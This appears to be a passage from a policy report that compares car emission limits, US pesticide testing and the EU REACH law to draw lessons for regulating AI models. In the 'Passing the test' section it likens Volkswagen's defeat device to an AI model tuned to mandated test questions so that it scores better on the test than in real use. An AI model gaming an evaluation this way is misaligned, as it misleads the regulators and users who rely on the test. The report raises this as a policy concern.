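The 1970 law required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by about 90 per cent from their 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by about 90 per cent from their 1971 level by 1976. A car had to stay within the limits for its first 50,000 miles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a single one-year extension if companies could not comply despite "all good faith efforts".

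The table draws on Dexter and on Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. It lists the national limits, in grams per mile. California set its own.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 law | Original model year | Limit for 1975 cars | Model year when the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
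| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Five companies asked for the extension in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. Four of them went to court, and in February 1973 the judges ordered the agency to hold new hearings because it had not properly examined the industry's case. The EPA then granted a one-year delay and set interim limits. Congress moved the original limits to 1977, and the EPA put them off again in 1975 over a fear that converters might emit dangerous sulphates, which turned out to be unfounded. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to the start of the 1980s and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0.

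Despite the delays, the law produced a large change because most cars could not meet even the interim limits through engine tuning alone. The EPA had chosen those limits to push carmakers toward catalytic converters. General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on three-quarters, Ford on 70 per cent and American Motors on a third. Legislators who set an ambitious limit on AI models should probably take as much care over the interim limit as the final one, since the interim limit may be the one developers have to meet.

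### Who did the research, and who paid

Catalyst makers had the most to gain from a strict limit, and they did much of the work that showed it was feasible. At the 1972 hearings the carmakers testified that no technology was ready for mass production. Engelhard Minerals and Chemicals, which was developing a converter with Ford, testified that its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles on the road and would probably last the full 50,000. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced a successful 50,000-mile test. Ford repeated its objection and added that Engelhard had not followed the EPA's driving pattern. By then Ford had signed a contract with Engelhard for up to 60 per cent of its converters for the 1975 to 1977 model years.

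A supplier that contradicted a carmaker could lose that customer. Engelhard officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company for a competitor, Universal Oil Products, to punish it for speaking out. Chrysler said that it had changed supplier for economic reasons, and Ruckelshaus openly suggested that Chrysler might have committed perjury. Whoever was right, a firm that depended on the carmakers had contradicted them by telling regulators that the limits might be achievable.

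The first converters removed only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, by reacting them with oxygen. To remove nitrogen oxides, a catalyst has to take oxygen away from them. A three-way converter does both at once, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. With more air it stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with more fuel it stops removing the other two. Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973. It needed an exhaust sensor and a small computer to keep correcting the fuel mixture, so developing it took as much work in electronics as in chemistry.

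In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's Air Resources Board announced that a Volvo fitted with one had met the full limits of the 1970 law. The car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the limit, and had better fuel economy than Volvo's more polluting models. Engelhard had supplied the catalyst and the German firm Robert Bosch the sensor. Ford's chief of car engineering dismissed the announcement as "half a press release", and the critics had some good points. The test was easier than the EPA's, the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and nobody had yet made the system work on a six-cylinder engine.

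Volvo had a commercial motive. Rising wages in Sweden and a stronger krona were making its cars expensive in the United States, so it chose to compete on technology, as did Saab. Dexter thinks that without foreign carmakers the three-way system might never have proved practical and Congress might have weakened the limits. The research that kept the standard in place therefore came from a small competitor and its suppliers. The companies with the largest budgets followed, and General Motors later decided to fit three-way converters to all its cars from the 1981 model year.

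The large carmakers did spend money on research at the start, but most of the spending that the law caused was on parts for every car. One observer estimated in 1975 that General Motors had spent about $215 million developing its first converters. The converters added about $110 to the price of a car, or $220 million for two million cars, and General Motors sold more cars than that in a year. Lee and colleagues cite a later EPA estimate of about $746 per car for equipment that met the 90 per cent cuts.

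Purchases from suppliers make this distinction harder to draw. Engelhard did its early research at its own risk and recovered the cost through the price of its converters, so Ford's accounts record that money as spending on parts. Outside testing of AI models raises the same accounting problem, but the testers sell a different kind of product. Engelhard sold a device that cleaned the exhaust, and it could sell much the same device to Ford, General Motors and six foreign carmakers. A firm that tests an AI model sells a finding about that model, which makes the model safer only if the developer acts on it.

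### What the patents show

To measure how much the industry invented, Lee and colleagues counted US patents on car emission control from 1970 to 1998. A search by patent category alone would have included catalysts for power stations, so they also searched abstracts for words such as "exhaust" and "catalytic converter" and read the results to remove irrelevant ones, which left 2,098 patents. They dated each patent by when the firm applied, because the time the patent office takes to decide varies.

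Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then climbed again as California and Congress prepared and passed tighter limits. Suppliers received roughly 55 per cent of the patents over the whole period, slightly more than carmakers. The later article *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) adds evidence from expert interviews and engineers' conference papers. It concludes that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over the leading role. This is plausible, because a chemical firm can supply a catalyst, but fitting it to an engine's electronics is hard for an outside firm.

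Lee and colleagues' 2007 paper tests the link with regulation more formally. In simplified form, the model is

expected patents in a year = exp(a + b × C + other factors)

where C is the estimated cost of emission control equipment in the previous year, which stands in for how strict the rules were. The other factors include the number of car patents of all kinds. Both a and b can differ between seven periods, so the model can pick up a strong response to the rules in one decade and none in the next.

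The estimated link between cost and patents, b, was clearly positive only in 1970 to 1973 and 1990 to 1993, the years around the two most demanding laws. This was true for carmakers and suppliers separately. With all firms pooled, b was 0.061 in the first period and 0.003 in the second, so an extra unit of cost went with about 6 per cent more patents in the early 1970s and 0.3 per cent more in the early 1990s. Lee and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the earlier, stricter law had a stronger effect.

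The comparison is weak evidence. Cost varies only by year, so the model estimates each b from four or five annual values. Lee and colleagues also assumed that the cost of the devices did not change between 1970 and 1972, so the largest estimate depends on very little real variation in cost. A steep slope may only mean that firms filed many patents before they had bought much equipment.

Carmakers did the research first, while the limits were still a threat, and most of the compliance spending came later, when the inventing was largely over. Equipment costs jumped in 1975, when the first converters arrived, and again around 1981 with three-way converters, but patenting was falling in both periods. For 1978 to 1981 the estimated link between cost and patents is slightly negative. Lee and colleagues suggest that firms had already worked out three-way converters by the mid-1970s and that the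 1977 delay removed the urgency. Judging the law by spending in its first year of full force would therefore have missed most of the research.

A companion paper weakens the claim that the emission limits in particular caused the surge. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compared emission patents with 6,357 patents on car safety, such as airbags and seat belts. Regulators also used safety rules to try to force new technology. In 1970 the federal road safety agency required front seats to have protection that worked without any action by the driver, in practice airbags, by July 1973. General Motors fitted airbags to a thousand Chevrolets as a trial and then offered them as an option, but gave up after selling only about 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976. Airbags became standard on some American cars only in the late 1980s, when carmakers thought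 customers would pay for them.

Yet safety patents followed nearly the same curve as emission patents, rising in the 1970s, falling in the 1980s and rising again in the 1990s. One explanation is that both sets of rules produced research, but only one set got that research into cars. Another is that both curves follow the general level of invention in the industry. The two papers disagree about the second explanation. Total car patenting strongly predicts emission patents in the companion paper but has no significant effect in the paper on emissions alone, although the data are almost the same. The burst of emission patents in the early 1970s still fits the history too well to be a coincidence, but the size of the law's effect on research is uncertain.

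The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the different outcomes for converters and airbags to who could grant a delay. The road safety agency could postpone its own rule, but the EPA could grant only a short extension, and carmakers who wanted more had to persuade Congress. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it ignores how hard each technology was to develop and how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers. Both explanations could be right. Judged by patents alone, the airbag rule would have looked like a success for fifteen years while hardly anyone had an airbag.

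Lee and colleagues also asked whether the American rules made American firms more inventive than foreign ones, as Michael Porter's hypothesis about environmental rules suggests. They found some support for this in the early 1970s. But once the model accounts for foreign firms' patents, the estimate for all American firms together is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it is not significant when costs are averaged over three years. Foreign firms filed more patents overall, about 40 a year against 28 for American firms. The limits applied to every car sold in the United States, so Volvo and Honda had the same reason to invent as Ford.

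### Other research, and the carmakers' case

The car evidence doesn't settle whether emission work displaced other research, which is the question that matters most for AI. Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether it did. Patents cannot show this, because a cancelled project leaves no patent.

A study at the MIT Energy Laboratory for the National Science Foundation found that some alternatives to the ordinary petrol engine with possible long-term benefits were not getting enough attention. It estimated that their funding needed to grow two- to fivefold, to between $15 million and $35 million a year. That implies a starting level of around $7 million, a small fraction of what General Motors alone had reportedly spent on converters. The study attributed the neglect to uncertainty about technology and regulation. This is weak evidence that the emission limits crowded out such research,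 since nobody knows what companies would have spent on these engines without the law, and carmakers had little reason to replace an engine they already built by the million.

Some research did change direction. Chrysler had designed a "lean-burn" engine that controlled the spark electronically to burn fuel more completely, so it produced less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide and needed no converter. Honda's CVCC engine, which worked differently, had met the original 1975 limits by December 1972, also without a converter. But hot, efficient combustion produces nitrogen oxides, and as the limit on those tightened, neither engine could meet the strictest version without add-on devices that might severely impair it. Chrysler planned 200,000 lean-burn cars for the 1976 model year and cut the number to 65,000. Some observers told the *New York Times* that regulation was a bigger reason for the cut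 than technical trouble.

The law named no technology, but its three strict limits together left only one practical way to comply. Carmakers therefore had a reasonable complaint that the standard in effect chose the technology for them. Chrysler asked Congress to hold the limits steady until 1979 to give other approaches time. Similarly, if a safety limit on AI models required a very low rate of harmful answers by an early date, a developer might put its staff into filters that block bad outputs and drop slower work on why models produce them.

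The industry's broader argument was about cost. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said in 1970 that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy". He was wrong about the economy, but the carmakers were right about the schedule, as no company met the original limits across its whole range by 1975 or 1976. The devices that firms used to reduce nitrogen oxides in the meantime made engines less responsive and increased their fuel use. The catalytic converter let engineers tune engines for efficiency again. General Motors, whose cars had the worst fuel economy of any American company's in 1974, told Congress that the fuel saved would pay for the device. It also had its own investment to recover, which may be why it defended converters when Ford and Chrysler did not.

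The industry was not united on principle either. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay extra for a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*). The same problem arises with AI harms that fall on people who aren't customers. It also explains why converters and airbags took different paths, since a driver who buys an airbag at least benefits from it.

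A history of engine electronics published by Equitable Growth (2016) describes how the sensors and computers that engineers added to control exhaust were used in the 1980s and 1990s to improve combustion in general. The mandated research thus made cars better in ways that had little to do with emissions. A similar spillover from mandated AI safety research would be a more mixed benefit, because it could make the next model more capable.

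### Passing the test

A performance standard depends on accurate measurement. American regulators judge a car mainly by a laboratory test, in which it runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming about 482,000 diesel cars to detect the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

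The regulator measured nitrogen oxide emissions in the laboratory. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that staff had turned to software that recognized the test after realizing that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits and also attracted enough customers. The standard had redirected engineering effort, as its designers intended, but part of that effort went into recognizing the test.

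Ford had raised a milder version of this problem in 1972, when it objected that Engelhard's converter had passed with fuel and oil that ordinary drivers could not buy. An AI developer could train a model on questions like those in a mandated test, and the model would then do better on the test than in use. This can happen without fraud, or even intent, if developers keep the changes that raise the score. Volkswagen's cheating was exposed by a second test that the company had not prepared for, under conditions closer to real use.

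UN Regulation 155, the cybersecurity rule that the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, sets a process requirement with no numerical limit. A carmaker must have an approved system for finding and managing hacking risks, and must show that it has applied the system to each type of vehicle. A company with good procedures can treat much of this as documentation, but an old design may need new electronics. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not comply, and continued to sell it in other markets. Withdrawing a car loses sales but requires no research, and a frontier developer facing a process requirement in one region could make the same choice.

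## US pesticide testing rules and chemical firms' research budgets

Since 1972, companies have had to pay for a long list of health and environmental tests, send the results to the EPA, and have the product registered before they can sell a new pesticide in the United States. Pesticide law mostly prescribes the work itself, unlike the car emission limits, which set a result and left the method to the manufacturer. Companies count this work as research, so the industry's figures show unusually directly what happens to research budgets when a government orders part of the research.

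### Tests before sale

A federal law from the 1940s required manufacturers to register their pesticides and put a toxicity warning on the label. By 1970, regulators in practice checked whether a product worked and whether it could poison someone quickly. The 1972 amendment required the EPA to also consider long-term illness and harm to fish and wildlife. It let the agency withdraw products that posed unreasonable risks, and required the agency to re-register pesticides already on sale under current standards.

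US rules can now require as many as 70 kinds of test for a pesticide. Laboratories feed the chemical to animals for up to 90 days to look for medium-term damage, and for much longer to look for cancer. They follow animals through two generations to see whether it harms reproduction, and check for birth defects and genetic mutations. Other tests measure its effects on aquatic life, wildlife and farm workers. The full set costs millions of dollars and can take several years.

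The EPA expanded its testing requirements gradually, publishing formal rules in 1978 and 1982 and drafting more in 1994. It estimated that the 1978 rules raised the cost of the required tests to 30 per cent above the 1972 level, and the 1982 rules to 95 per cent above it. Companies acted before the rules were published because developing a pesticide took seven years or more, so a firm had to guess which tests the agency would want by the time it applied. EPA economists recalled that applicants were meeting some of the 1978 rules as early as 1972. If AI developers also anticipate rules, comparing their spending before and after a law takes effect will understate the law's effect.

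Re-registration of old pesticides went slowly. *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989) reports that Congress failed to amend the law in 1982 and 1986, then in 1988 passed a version without the most controversial parts, such as rules on groundwater. That version greatly sped up the review of old pesticides, whose makers had tested them by methods that were by then obsolete. The makers therefore had to spend research money on keeping their existing products on the market.

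Congress also had to decide who should pay for testing when two companies sold similar products. Under a 1978 amendment, a later manufacturer could rely on the original maker's test data but had to compensate that company, with arbitrators setting the amount if the two could not agree. The EU faced the same problem when it designed registration under its REACH chemicals law.

### What the testing did to research budgets

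Michael Ollinger and Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, made the most detailed study of how firms responded. In *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry* (1995), they concluded that regulation led to fewer but less toxic new chemical pesticides, favoured large firms over small ones, pushed companies out of markets for minor crops and encouraged them to develop alternatives to chemicals. They set out the data and estimates behind these conclusions in several related papers.

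According to annual surveys by the industry's trade association, health and environmental testing grew from 14 per cent of the industry's spending on pesticide research in 1970 to 47 per cent in 1989. Over the same period, the average time needed to develop a pesticide rose from seven years to eleven.

Whether testing's growing share of research budgets reduced the search for new products depends on how much total budgets grew. Suppose a firm spent 100 units on research in 1970, 14 on testing and 86 on finding and developing pesticides. If its budget stayed at 100, testing would have taken 47 by 1989 and product research would have fallen to 53, a cut of 38 per cent. To keep product research at 86 with testing at 47 per cent of the budget, the firm would have had to raise its total budget to 162. Its reported research spending would then have risen by 62 per cent, with the entire increase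 going to testing.

CAST's *Impact of Government Regulation on the Development of Chemical Pesticides* (1981), an earlier report by a task force of agricultural scientists and economists, found that regulation increased research spending but also moved money from making, screening and field-testing new chemicals to administration, environmental tests and the measurement of residues. The mandate thus probably added to research spending while crowding out some work on new chemicals, and the research total alone would not have shown the crowding out.

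The law accounts for only part of the 47 per cent. The industry was already spending 14 per cent on testing before the 1972 amendment, partly because older rules required some tests and partly because farmers prefer products that are safe to use. That preference was weak, though. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite a study of herbicides in which farmers' demand responded about twenty times as strongly to effectiveness as to safety. Without a mandate, customers would have given firms little reason to triple the share of research that went to testing.

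Measured research spending also depends on what counts as research. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo assumed that the testing category included the cost of registering a product with the EPA, so a company's payments for preparing an application could count as research even though the work produced no knowledge usable for other chemicals. If a frontier developer recorded the cost of its Model Reports in the same way, it would appear to spend more on safety research when the increase was really compliance work.

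### Fewer new pesticides

Firms registered 46 new chemical pesticides in 1972 to 1976 and 30 in 1985 to 1989. To find out how much of the fall was due to regulation, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, in *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, a journal article of 1998, used data on the twenty or so largest firms from 1972 to 1991. In simplified form, their main estimate is

ln(new pesticides) = a + 0.88 × ln(research) − 2.0 × ln(testing cost) + other factors

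The research variable is the firm's average spending over the years it takes to develop a product, and the testing cost variable is an index built from EPA estimates. Other variables include the firm's market share and whether it was a foreign company bringing in products it had developed abroad. Because the variables are logarithms, the coefficients are roughly percentage responses. If a firm's research spending stays the same, a 10 per cent rise in testing costs is associated with about 20 per cent fewer new pesticides.

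Two other measures of strictness gave similar results. A 10 per cent rise in testing's share of industry research was associated with 15 per cent fewer new products, and a 10 per cent rise in the EPA's pesticide staff was associated with 16 per cent fewer.

The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate is implausibly large. The testing index roughly doubled over the period. Taken literally, an estimate of −2.0 means that this would cut new pesticides by three-quarters, but they actually fell by about a third. Research spending would have had to almost triple to make up the difference. The estimates also vary with the specification. In Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo's 1995 working paper, which has the same title as the article, a 10 per cent rise in testing's share cut new pesticides by only 2.4 per cent. An earlier thesis by Upton Hatch, which measured strictness by development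 time, put the total decline due to regulation between 1968 and 1982 at 7 to 9 per cent.

The measure based on testing's share can also overstate the effect of regulation. If firms cut their search for new chemicals for an unrelated reason, such as a shrinking market, testing becomes a larger share of what is left, and the model would show regulation causing the decline. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo prefer the EPA cost index, which firms could not influence in this way, but it is the same for every firm in a given year and changes only when the rules do.

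By 1982, American farmers were treating almost 95 per cent of their corn, cotton and soybean land, so a new product had to displace an old one. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo tried to allow for this with a measure of industry growth. When they split the study period in half, they found a clear effect of regulation from 1972 to 1981 and no consistent effect afterwards. They take this to mean that the rules had stopped getting much stricter. Alternatively, firms may have learned by then which chemicals would pass.

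New pesticide registrations for vegetables, fruit and other minor crops fell from 62 in 1972–1976 to 15 in 1985–1989, while those for corn, soybeans and other major crops hardly changed. Testing costs about the same whether a pesticide will be used on a million acres or ten thousand, so it discouraged registrations for small markets first. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Pesticides* explains that sales for these uses are often too small to pay for registration, and that the law now makes registering them cheaper. Unless the law exempted specialised AI models, a costly test required for every model could similarly discourage them before it affected the largest ones.

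### Less toxic pesticides

Using a model of toxicity, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that a 10 per cent rise in testing costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, increased the number of less toxic products by 5 per cent. They estimated in a 1995 working paper that changing the toxicity of one new pesticide cost about $29 million in industry testing. Some critics of the law had instead predicted that it would make pesticides more dangerous, because firms with higher costs to recover would favour chemicals that killed many kinds of pest, which tend to do more damage elsewhere.

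The underlying counts, which the table regroups from the article's yearly figures, are less clear. A pesticide can have more than one harmful effect.

| Years | New pesticides | With any listed harm | Chronic illness | Harm to fish or wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–76 | 46 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| 1977–81 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 1982–86 | 34 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 1987–89 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 7 |

About three-fifths of new pesticides had some listed harm at the start of the period and two-thirds at the end. The share that harmed fish or wildlife stayed near 40 per cent. Only the share with chronic health effects fell, from 13 to 3 per cent, and only in the last few years. The article reports this as a fall from 22 to 6 per cent of new pesticides, but those are shares of the pesticides with a listed harm. The 13 and 3 per cent figures are rough, because in 1973 and 1987 the article counts more harmful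 pesticides than new ones.

The positive result therefore depends heavily on the statistical model. The model assumes that spending on product research raises toxicity, since a more effective poison is usually more poisonous to other things, and regulation's estimated effect is to limit that increase. This is a sensible idea, but the model is fitted to 18 yearly observations, each a four-year average that overlaps with its neighbours. The toxicity ratings also come from reference works of the early 1990s. By then, scientists had had almost twenty years to discover the long-term effects of a pesticide from 1974 but only a few years for one from 1988, so newer products would look safer even if they were not.

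The compounds that firms abandoned are better evidence. After the EPA banned DDT and several other chemicals that persist in the environment, companies dropped work on similar compounds and looked for ones that break down quickly. The bans may have mattered more than the tests, although the agency could hardly have justified the bans without test results. This suggests that AI testing mandates would redirect research most if a bad result could keep a product off the market.

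### Small firms

Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo (1994), in *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice*, counted the companies that did pesticide research and either introduced products or ranked among the top twenty sellers. There were 33 in 1972 and 19 in 1989. The number of smaller companies, measured by worldwide pesticide sales, fell from 16 to 6, and the number of larger ones fell from 17 to 13. Foreign companies' share of the American market rose from 18 to 43 per cent.

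They then related the number of firms each year to testing's share of research spending, the ratio of research spending to sales, pollution control costs, industry growth and the value of farm land. Each rise of three percentage points in the testing share was associated with the loss of about one small firm. Large firms also left, but at less than half that rate. The testing share rose by 28 points over the whole period, enough on this estimate to account for nine or ten of the ten small-firm departures.

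That explanation seems too complete, since falling land values and slower industry growth also drove firms out in the same model. The dates fit those causes at least as well. The number of firms rose to 36 in the mid-1970s and was still 36 in 1979, after several years of tougher testing. Most of the departures came after 1983, when the farm economy was in trouble. With 18 yearly observations and five explanatory variables that moved together, the model cannot reliably separate their effects.

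Some of these "small" firms were also the pesticide businesses of large corporations, including Mobil, Gulf and PPG, that could have paid for the tests. These corporations probably left because pesticides no longer earned enough to be worth the trouble. Many firms in the group sold their operations to bigger competitors, which may have continued some of the research.

Later evidence nonetheless supports the claim that testing rules favour large firms. The *North America and Europe (NAE) Report*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research, concludes that increasingly strict pesticide regulation has kept small companies out of the industry. The same pressure would probably be weaker among frontier developers, because training a leading model already costs far more than testing it.

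### Routine tests and new methods

No study has measured how much of the mandated testing produced new methods. Most of it must have been routine, because the rules depend on standard tests. The EPA can compare two chemicals only if laboratories measure them in the same way, for example by finding the dose that kills half of the test animals. A company that invented a better measure would still have had to run the standard one, and would have risked a delay while regulators decided whether to accept the new result.

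Firms did have a reason to do original research on predicting early which compounds would turn out to be toxic. The 1995 working paper describes how a company narrows its candidates through laboratory screening and then larger field trials, with costs rising at each stage. A chemical that fails the EPA's tests late wastes years of work. What a firm learned about predicting toxicity could also help with its next chemical. But a company would probably have booked this research under the search for new products. In that case, the testing share would leave out the most useful safety research the law caused.

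Frontier developers could have the same accounting problem, with the more important work less likely to be counted as safety spending. If a mandate led a developer to change how it trained models so that they passed a safety test the first time, the developer might record the cost as ordinary training research but would record the cost of running the test as safety spending.

Some of the new methods came from outside the regulated industry. In the early 1970s Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a quick test that uses bacteria to detect chemicals that cause mutations, and laboratories around the world adopted it. Public research produced the test, although mandated testing created a large market for such a method.

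### Industrial Bio-Test

Many chemical companies hired contract laboratories to run some of these tests. One such laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Northbrook, Illinois, by most accounts did more than a third of the country's toxicology testing at its peak. Its customers included makers of pesticides, drugs and household products.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, noticed irregularities in the laboratory's study of an arthritis drug, and inspectors examined its records. They found that staff had invented results, replaced dead animals without recording it and reported tests they had not carried out properly. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former managers of fraud. The case concerned four products, including a weedkiller and a pesticide against soil worms.

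The EPA and Canadian regulators had to review the laboratory's pesticide studies again, and they found most of those they examined invalid. Manufacturers then had to replace the invalid data. Some of the spending on testing in the late 1970s and 1980s therefore went to repeating work that companies had already paid for. This repeat testing would have raised testing's share of research spending just as a new safety test would.

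The laboratory had little reason to be careful. Manufacturers needed reports that the EPA would accept, and had no commercial use for unfavorable findings about chemicals they wanted to sell. Regulators read summaries and rarely saw the animals or the raw data. The laboratory itself supplied the false result, whereas Volkswagen later deceived regulators by making its cars behave differently during a test. Firms that audit AI models for the developers who pay them face a similar conflict of interest.

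The government responded with rules on good laboratory practice. The Food and Drug Administration issued its version in 1978, and the EPA followed for pesticides in 1983. A laboratory must write a plan before a study starts and name one scientist responsible for the whole study. It must keep the raw data and tissue samples, and employ quality inspectors who do not work on the study they check. Government inspectors can visit and compare the final report with the original records.

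These rules make fraud harder, because a dishonest laboratory now has to forge a consistent set of records signed by several people. They also make every study more expensive, because of the extra record-keeping and checks. They do not improve a weak test, because a laboratory can follow good practice exactly while feeding the wrong dose to the wrong species, if the approved plan specifies it.

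## The EU's REACH chemicals law: research, paperwork and consultants

US pesticide law makes companies test a narrow class of products before selling them. REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force in the EU since June 2007, puts a similar duty on companies that make or import almost any chemical, including those already on the market. The law requires companies to test and report on chemicals and lets the EU ban them, so one can compare how the same industry responded to each. The European Commission has surveyed companies about whether the law took staff and money away from their research.

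### How the law works

A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration file describes the substance's properties, hazards and uses, and larger amounts require more tests. For substances already on sale, the deadline was 2010 for companies handling 1,000 tonnes or more a year, 2013 for 100 tonnes or more, and 2018 for smaller amounts.

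Companies registering the same substance have to share data, mainly to avoid repeating tests on animals. Usually one of them, the lead registrant, submits the main file, and the others pay for a "letter of access" that lets them rely on that file. A company can leave out a test if it gives a valid reason. For example, it can predict the result from tests on a similar chemical ("read-across") or from a computer model of how chemical structure affects toxicity.

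Authorisation applies to the most hazardous substances, such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. ECHA first puts a substance on a public candidate list. The Commission can then move it to an authorisation list and set a date after which nobody may use it without permission. A restriction limits or bans a substance, or one of its uses, for everyone.

In this report's terms, registration is mostly a mix of process requirement and disclosure rule. A company has to collect and report information, but it can usually go on selling the substance whatever the tests show. Authorisation and restriction can take the substance off the market.

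REACH also has exemptions meant to protect research. A company can use a substance in a pilot plant or a production trial for five years without registering it. Large firms made 82 per cent of the notifications under this exemption between 2008 and 2014. Laboratory research on less than one tonne a year is exempt from authorisation and restriction, though some companies said this was too little for the testing they needed.

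### Research staff and money

The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy working for the Commission, surveyed 500 chemical companies about innovation in September 2011, less than a year after the first deadline. The European Commission's *General Report on REACH* (2013) gives the main results. More than 60 per cent of the companies said REACH had diverted resources from other research. Nearly half of these said their total research spending had risen to compensate. Roughly three companies in ten therefore diverted resources from other research without raising the total, which is crowding out.

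In the same survey, 40 per cent of companies reported shifting research or similar work toward health, safety and the environment in ways they would not have done without the law. Five per cent said they had fundamentally rethought their research. Of the evidence on REACH, this comes closest to showing the effect that advocates of AI mandates hope for. But the companies themselves judged what they would have done without the law, and some may have counted the registration work as part of the shift.

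CSES and two other consultancies repeated the exercise after the second deadline, in the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). Interviewers telephoned 13,254 firms in 15 countries and completed 1,076 interviews, a response rate of 8 per cent. The phone survey had quotas for company size, country and role in the supply chain. A separate online questionnaire drew 566 responses.

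In the telephone survey, 26 per cent of firms said that REACH had led them to do more research, compared with 8 per cent in the online survey. Firms were also more likely to say by telephone that they had launched new products with knowledge gained through compliance, by 22 per cent to 17. The consultants could not explain the gap with confidence, but thought that the online respondents had more experience of REACH. If so, the lower online figures are more reliable.

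Even those figures may be too high. The consultants went back to 83 firms that had reported business opportunities and asked about them. Of the 28 that replied, six had a real example. One had used the research exemption to turn a by-product into something it could sell. Another said only that the law had closed off some lines of research and supported the line the firm was already following.

The study's summary puts the share of firms that moved research staff to compliance at nearly half, but its detailed conclusions put it at about a third, with a fifth of firms describing the move as temporary and an eighth as permanent. The summary seems to count every firm that did not answer "no", so a third is probably more accurate.

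Of the 75 firms that estimated the share of research staff they had moved, 36 per cent said less than 10 per cent, 28 per cent said 11 to 25 per cent, and 23 per cent said 26 to 50 per cent. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 20 per cent. If a third of all firms moved that much, the average firm moved about 7 per cent of its research staff, at least for a while. The estimate is rough because it gives small and large firms equal weight, but it suggests a noticeable loss of research staff but not a collapse.

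Moving 7 per cent of staff to compliance work could still matter a great deal to a frontier developer if they all came from one small team. A developer with 5 per cent of its researchers working on safety could move all of them to compliance without exceeding the chemical industry's average.

The share of firms reporting diverted research was lower in 2015 than in 2011, but the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. The 2015 consultants saw little change since the first deadline, except that a slightly smaller share of research resources went to compliance. Firms may have learned how to register, or the second deadline may have involved less work for the largest companies, which had registered their main products in 2010.

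Before the law passed, the accountancy firm KPMG studied companies that the proposals would affect and found that they would not increase their research spending, according to Times Higher Education (2005). This was a fair forecast for most companies, but a minority did more research and a larger number changed what their researchers worked on.

### Costs, consultants and small firms

The Commission had expected the first deadline to cost industry about €1.15 billion in 2011 prices. A second CSES survey, of more than 1,500 companies, put the actual cost at about €2.1 billion. Much of the difference was money that companies paid one another for existing test data. The forecast had left out these payments because they move money between firms and cost society nothing extra. Existing data made up half of the data collected for that deadline. Payments for it count as compliance spending in a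 company's accounts, although they funded no new tests.

Companies used computer predictions of toxicity much less than the European Commission had expected, so they had to get more data by more expensive means. The Commission's 2015 study estimated that meeting the second deadline cost €459 million for 2,998 substances, about €153,000 each, which was within the range of the forecasts. For substances sold in amounts of 10 to 100 tonnes, one of the groups due in 2018, it estimated a cost of up to €1,136 million, against an original forecast of €581 million. The €1,136 million estimate was based on the assumption that regulators would not accept computer predictions and read-across (inferring a substance's properties from data on similar substances) in time.

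A cheaper method thus saves a company money only if the regulator accepts it. In the 2011 survey, many companies complained that ECHA interpreted the rules on predictions very strictly. ECHA had reason to be strict, since a company can easily use a prediction to avoid a test. But, as with pesticide tests, the strictness made research on better methods a riskier investment. An AI developer that invents a better safety evaluation than the one a law names would also risk having the regulator reject it.

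Most companies did the compliance work themselves. In the telephone survey, 23 per cent had outsourced part of it and only 5 per cent all of it, although 40 per cent of manufacturers had outsourced some. The work usually went to the team already responsible for health, safety and the environment. More than half of firms assigned the equivalent of one or two full-time people to it, and about 2 per cent assigned more than 20. Two-thirds of firms in the online survey preferred training existing staff to hiring new ones, which helps explain why some of the people doing the work came from research.

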